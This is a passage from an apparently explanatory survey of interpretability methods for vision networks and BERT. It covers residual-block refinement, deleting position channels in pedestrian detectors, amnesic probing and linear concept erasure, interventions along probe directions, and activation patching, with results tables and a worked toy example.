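where ∇ℒ(x) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours corrections that point against this direction. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, they did so on average in every block, most strongly in the later ones. When the researchers applied the network's final classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose gradually. The blocks mostly corrected pictures that the classifier had narrowly got wrong.

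The first block behaved differently in two of the four designs tested. Its correction was up to twice as large as its input, and removing it was catastrophic. Both designs had few convolutions outside the blocks, so the early blocks apparently had to build new features.

Gradual refinement plausibly explains why category error falls almost steadily across ResNet-50. It doesn't predict a similar improvement for position, because the corrections reduce the category loss. They could make position either easier or harder to decode.

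Later work found less redundancy than the first deletion experiments suggested. According to *Adaptive Depth Networks with Skippable Sub-Paths* (2023), most blocks in typical residual networks both refine existing features and learn new ones, so dropping blocks at random substantially harms the network. The paper trains selected blocks to focus on refining features, which makes them safe to skip. ResNet-50 has only sixteen blocks, so each probably matters more than each of the 54 blocks in the CIFAR network.

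Deleting a block after training also differs from training without it. *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* (2026) analyses networks that lack one block's correction at every step of training, so the remaining blocks can adapt. Training this way tests whether the block was needed at all, whereas deleting it afterwards measures how much the trained network depends on it.

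### Removing channels that change with position

To test whether a network uses position information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and observe the output. Xie and colleagues instead varied the training images, which shows how training affects the decodability of position but not whether the trained network uses it.

Islam and colleagues intervened on three networks that draw boxes around pedestrians in street scenes. To find position channels, they fed each network a picture and its mirror image, averaged each channel over its grid, and ranked the channels by how much their averages changed. They then set the top 100 channels to zero and compared the damage with that from removing 100 random channels. The table gives the error over all pedestrians. (The paper calls this measure mean average precision, but lower values are better, so it is probably a miss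 rate.)

| Detector | Intact | 100 random channels removed | 100 position channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 30.34 | 31.92 | 34.36 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 26.89 | 27.17 | 28.57 |
| CSP | 37.57 | 38.05 | 38.82 |

In Faster R-CNN, removing the position channels raised the error by 4.02 points, while removing random channels raised it by 1.58, a gap of 2.44 points. The gap was 1.40 points in Cascade R-CNN and 0.77 in CSP. It is hard to tell whether the CSP gap is due to chance without knowing how much the error varies from one random choice of channels to another.

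The effect was larger in a network based on ResNet-50 that labels every pixel of a street scene. The intact network scored 74.0% on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true regions. Removing 100 of its 2,048 channels lowered the score to 71.9% for position channels and 73.4% for randomly chosen ones. Removing 500 lowered it to 64.7% for position channels and 70.5% for random ones.

Mirroring a picture reverses the direction a pedestrian faces as well as changing their position, so a channel that responds to facing direction would also rank highly. Islam and colleagues considered the related concern that filters are asymmetric, and repeated the ranking with mirrored filters. But mirrored filters produce the same channel averages for a picture as the original filters do for its mirror image, apart from the effects of uneven padding. This check therefore can't separate position from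 facing direction.

The ranking may also favour channels with large activations, since these can change by larger amounts. Removing them would do more damage than removing random channels, whatever they encode. Islam and colleagues partly addressed this objection by separately identifying the channels that were more active when pedestrians were on the left and those that were more active when they were on the right. Removing the top ten left channels lowered the score on the left half of the picture by 0.6 points, compared with only 0.08 for the top ten right channels. A general difference in activity between position channels and random ones wouldn't produce this pattern.

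Setting a channel to zero can itself cause damage if the channel is rarely zero in normal use. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about diagrams, instead replaces activations with their average over many images, which removes what is specific to one image but keeps the general level of activity. Like Islam and colleagues, it uses random targets as a control, but the targets are locations rather than channels.

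The results from the detectors and the pixel-labelling network are reasonable evidence that some networks use position information encoded in their channels. But the correct output of these networks depends on where things are. Position matters less for ImageNet classification, so the same experiment on a classifier's class scores could give different results.

### Erasing a property

Position may lie along directions that involve many channels, each of which also encodes other things. Amnesic probing removes such directions instead of whole channels. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced it to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They fit a linear probe for a property and remove the part of the activations h that lies along its weight vector w:

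h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

They then fit a new probe to what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer. They then pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it still does its task. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, intact (%) | Property removed | Random directions removed |
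|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe predicted where phrases end with 83% accuracy, but removing that information didn't make word prediction worse. Removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction far more than removing random directions did. The experiment shows much less about grammatical relations, because it removed 738 directions, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of a property, but they compared only six properties.

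The main objection to this method is that it can also remove other properties. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the network the correct labels for the removed property and retraining its final step. Word accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case the procedure had evidently removed something else too.

This can happen even when the images are perfectly crossed. For example, a layer might have two activations, c + p and p, where c is +1 for a car and −1 for a chair, and p is +1 for an object on the right and −1 for one on the left. The network reads category by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives c at either position.

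| Object | Activations | First position probe removed | Second position probe removed | Difference of averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the right | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Car on the left | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Chair on the right | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Chair on the left | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The first position probe reads the second activation. After the procedure removes that activation, position can still sometimes be decoded from the first, so a second probe reads the first activation and the procedure removes it too. Category information is lost along with position. A researcher might conclude that the network used position to recognize cars, when its category readout had been cancelling position out.

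The last column shows a gentler method, mean projection, which removes only the direction from the average activation for objects on the left to the average for objects on the right, here (1, 1). Both positions then have the same average, so no linear probe fitted in the usual way can tell them apart, just as with objects A and B in the four-pixel example. Subtracting the second activation from the first still gives c. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that also blocks every linear probe while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends replacing repeated projection with one of these methods because they remove the target more precisely.

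Even these methods can't separate properties that are correlated in the images. If 90% of the cars and 10% of the chairs are on the right, the averages for left and right differ partly because of category. Mean projection then removes the direction (1.8, 1), and the category readout for a car on the right falls from 1 to 0.13, so a little noise would cause mistakes. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies in which linear erasure removed information that the task needed, and develops a method to retain more of it. For a ResNet, position should be crossed with the other properties as carefully in the images used to estimate the position direction as in those used to train a probe.

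Erasure can also remove too little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that an intervention has to be complete for the target property as well as selective. After linear erasure, position may remain in a nonlinear form that later layers can use. In a ResNet, erasing position from r(x) leaves any position information in x untouched, so the erasure has to act on the sum x + r(x). Even then, the next padded convolution can mark the border again. An unchanged class score therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use position unless the researcher also checked that position stayed unreadable in later layers.

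### Moving activations along a probe's direction

Another kind of intervention changes a property instead of removing it. If a network uses position, replacing the position information in the activations for an object on the left with that of an object on the right should change the output accordingly. Moving the activations along the probe's weight vector may be the wrong way to make this replacement, because the best direction for decoding a property can differ from the direction in which the activations change when the property does.

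In the example with cars and chairs, the position probe has weights (0, 1), but moving an object from left to right changes the activations by (2, 2). Adding 2 along the probe's direction to the activations for a chair on the left, (−2, −1), gives (−2, 1). The probe now classifies the object as on the right, but no real object produces these activations, and the category readout has changed from −1 to −3. Adding (2, 2) instead gives (0, 1), the activations for a chair on the right.

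*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in trained networks. Regression probes without a penalty on large weights could decode their target, but interventions along their directions didn't have the expected effect, even in a small transformer for which every possible input was available. Interventions along the directions of ridge probes mostly did have the expected effect if the researchers chose the penalty λ by how well interventions worked. Those probes pointed in directions along which the activations vary a lot. Choosing λ by prediction error, as in the selection procedure for readout layers, works for reading a property but may give a poor direction for changing it.

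The best layer for decoding a category may not be the best for intervening on it either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved the activations of ResNet-50 slightly along the direction of a "dog" probe and checked whether the probability of each ImageNet class rose. It rose about 70% of the time for dog breeds and about half the time for most other classes, as expected if the direction is related to dogs. But at several late layers the dog breeds no longer stood out, although category usually becomes easier to decode with depth.

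Activation patching doesn't need a probe direction, because it copies activations from one image into the network's processing of another. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, amnesic probing tests whether removing the information changes the network's behaviour, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce that behaviour.

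*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found opposite results from probing and patching in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' locations, but patching those activations no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, patching the same locations changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. A property can therefore be easiest to read in a layer after the network has finished using it.
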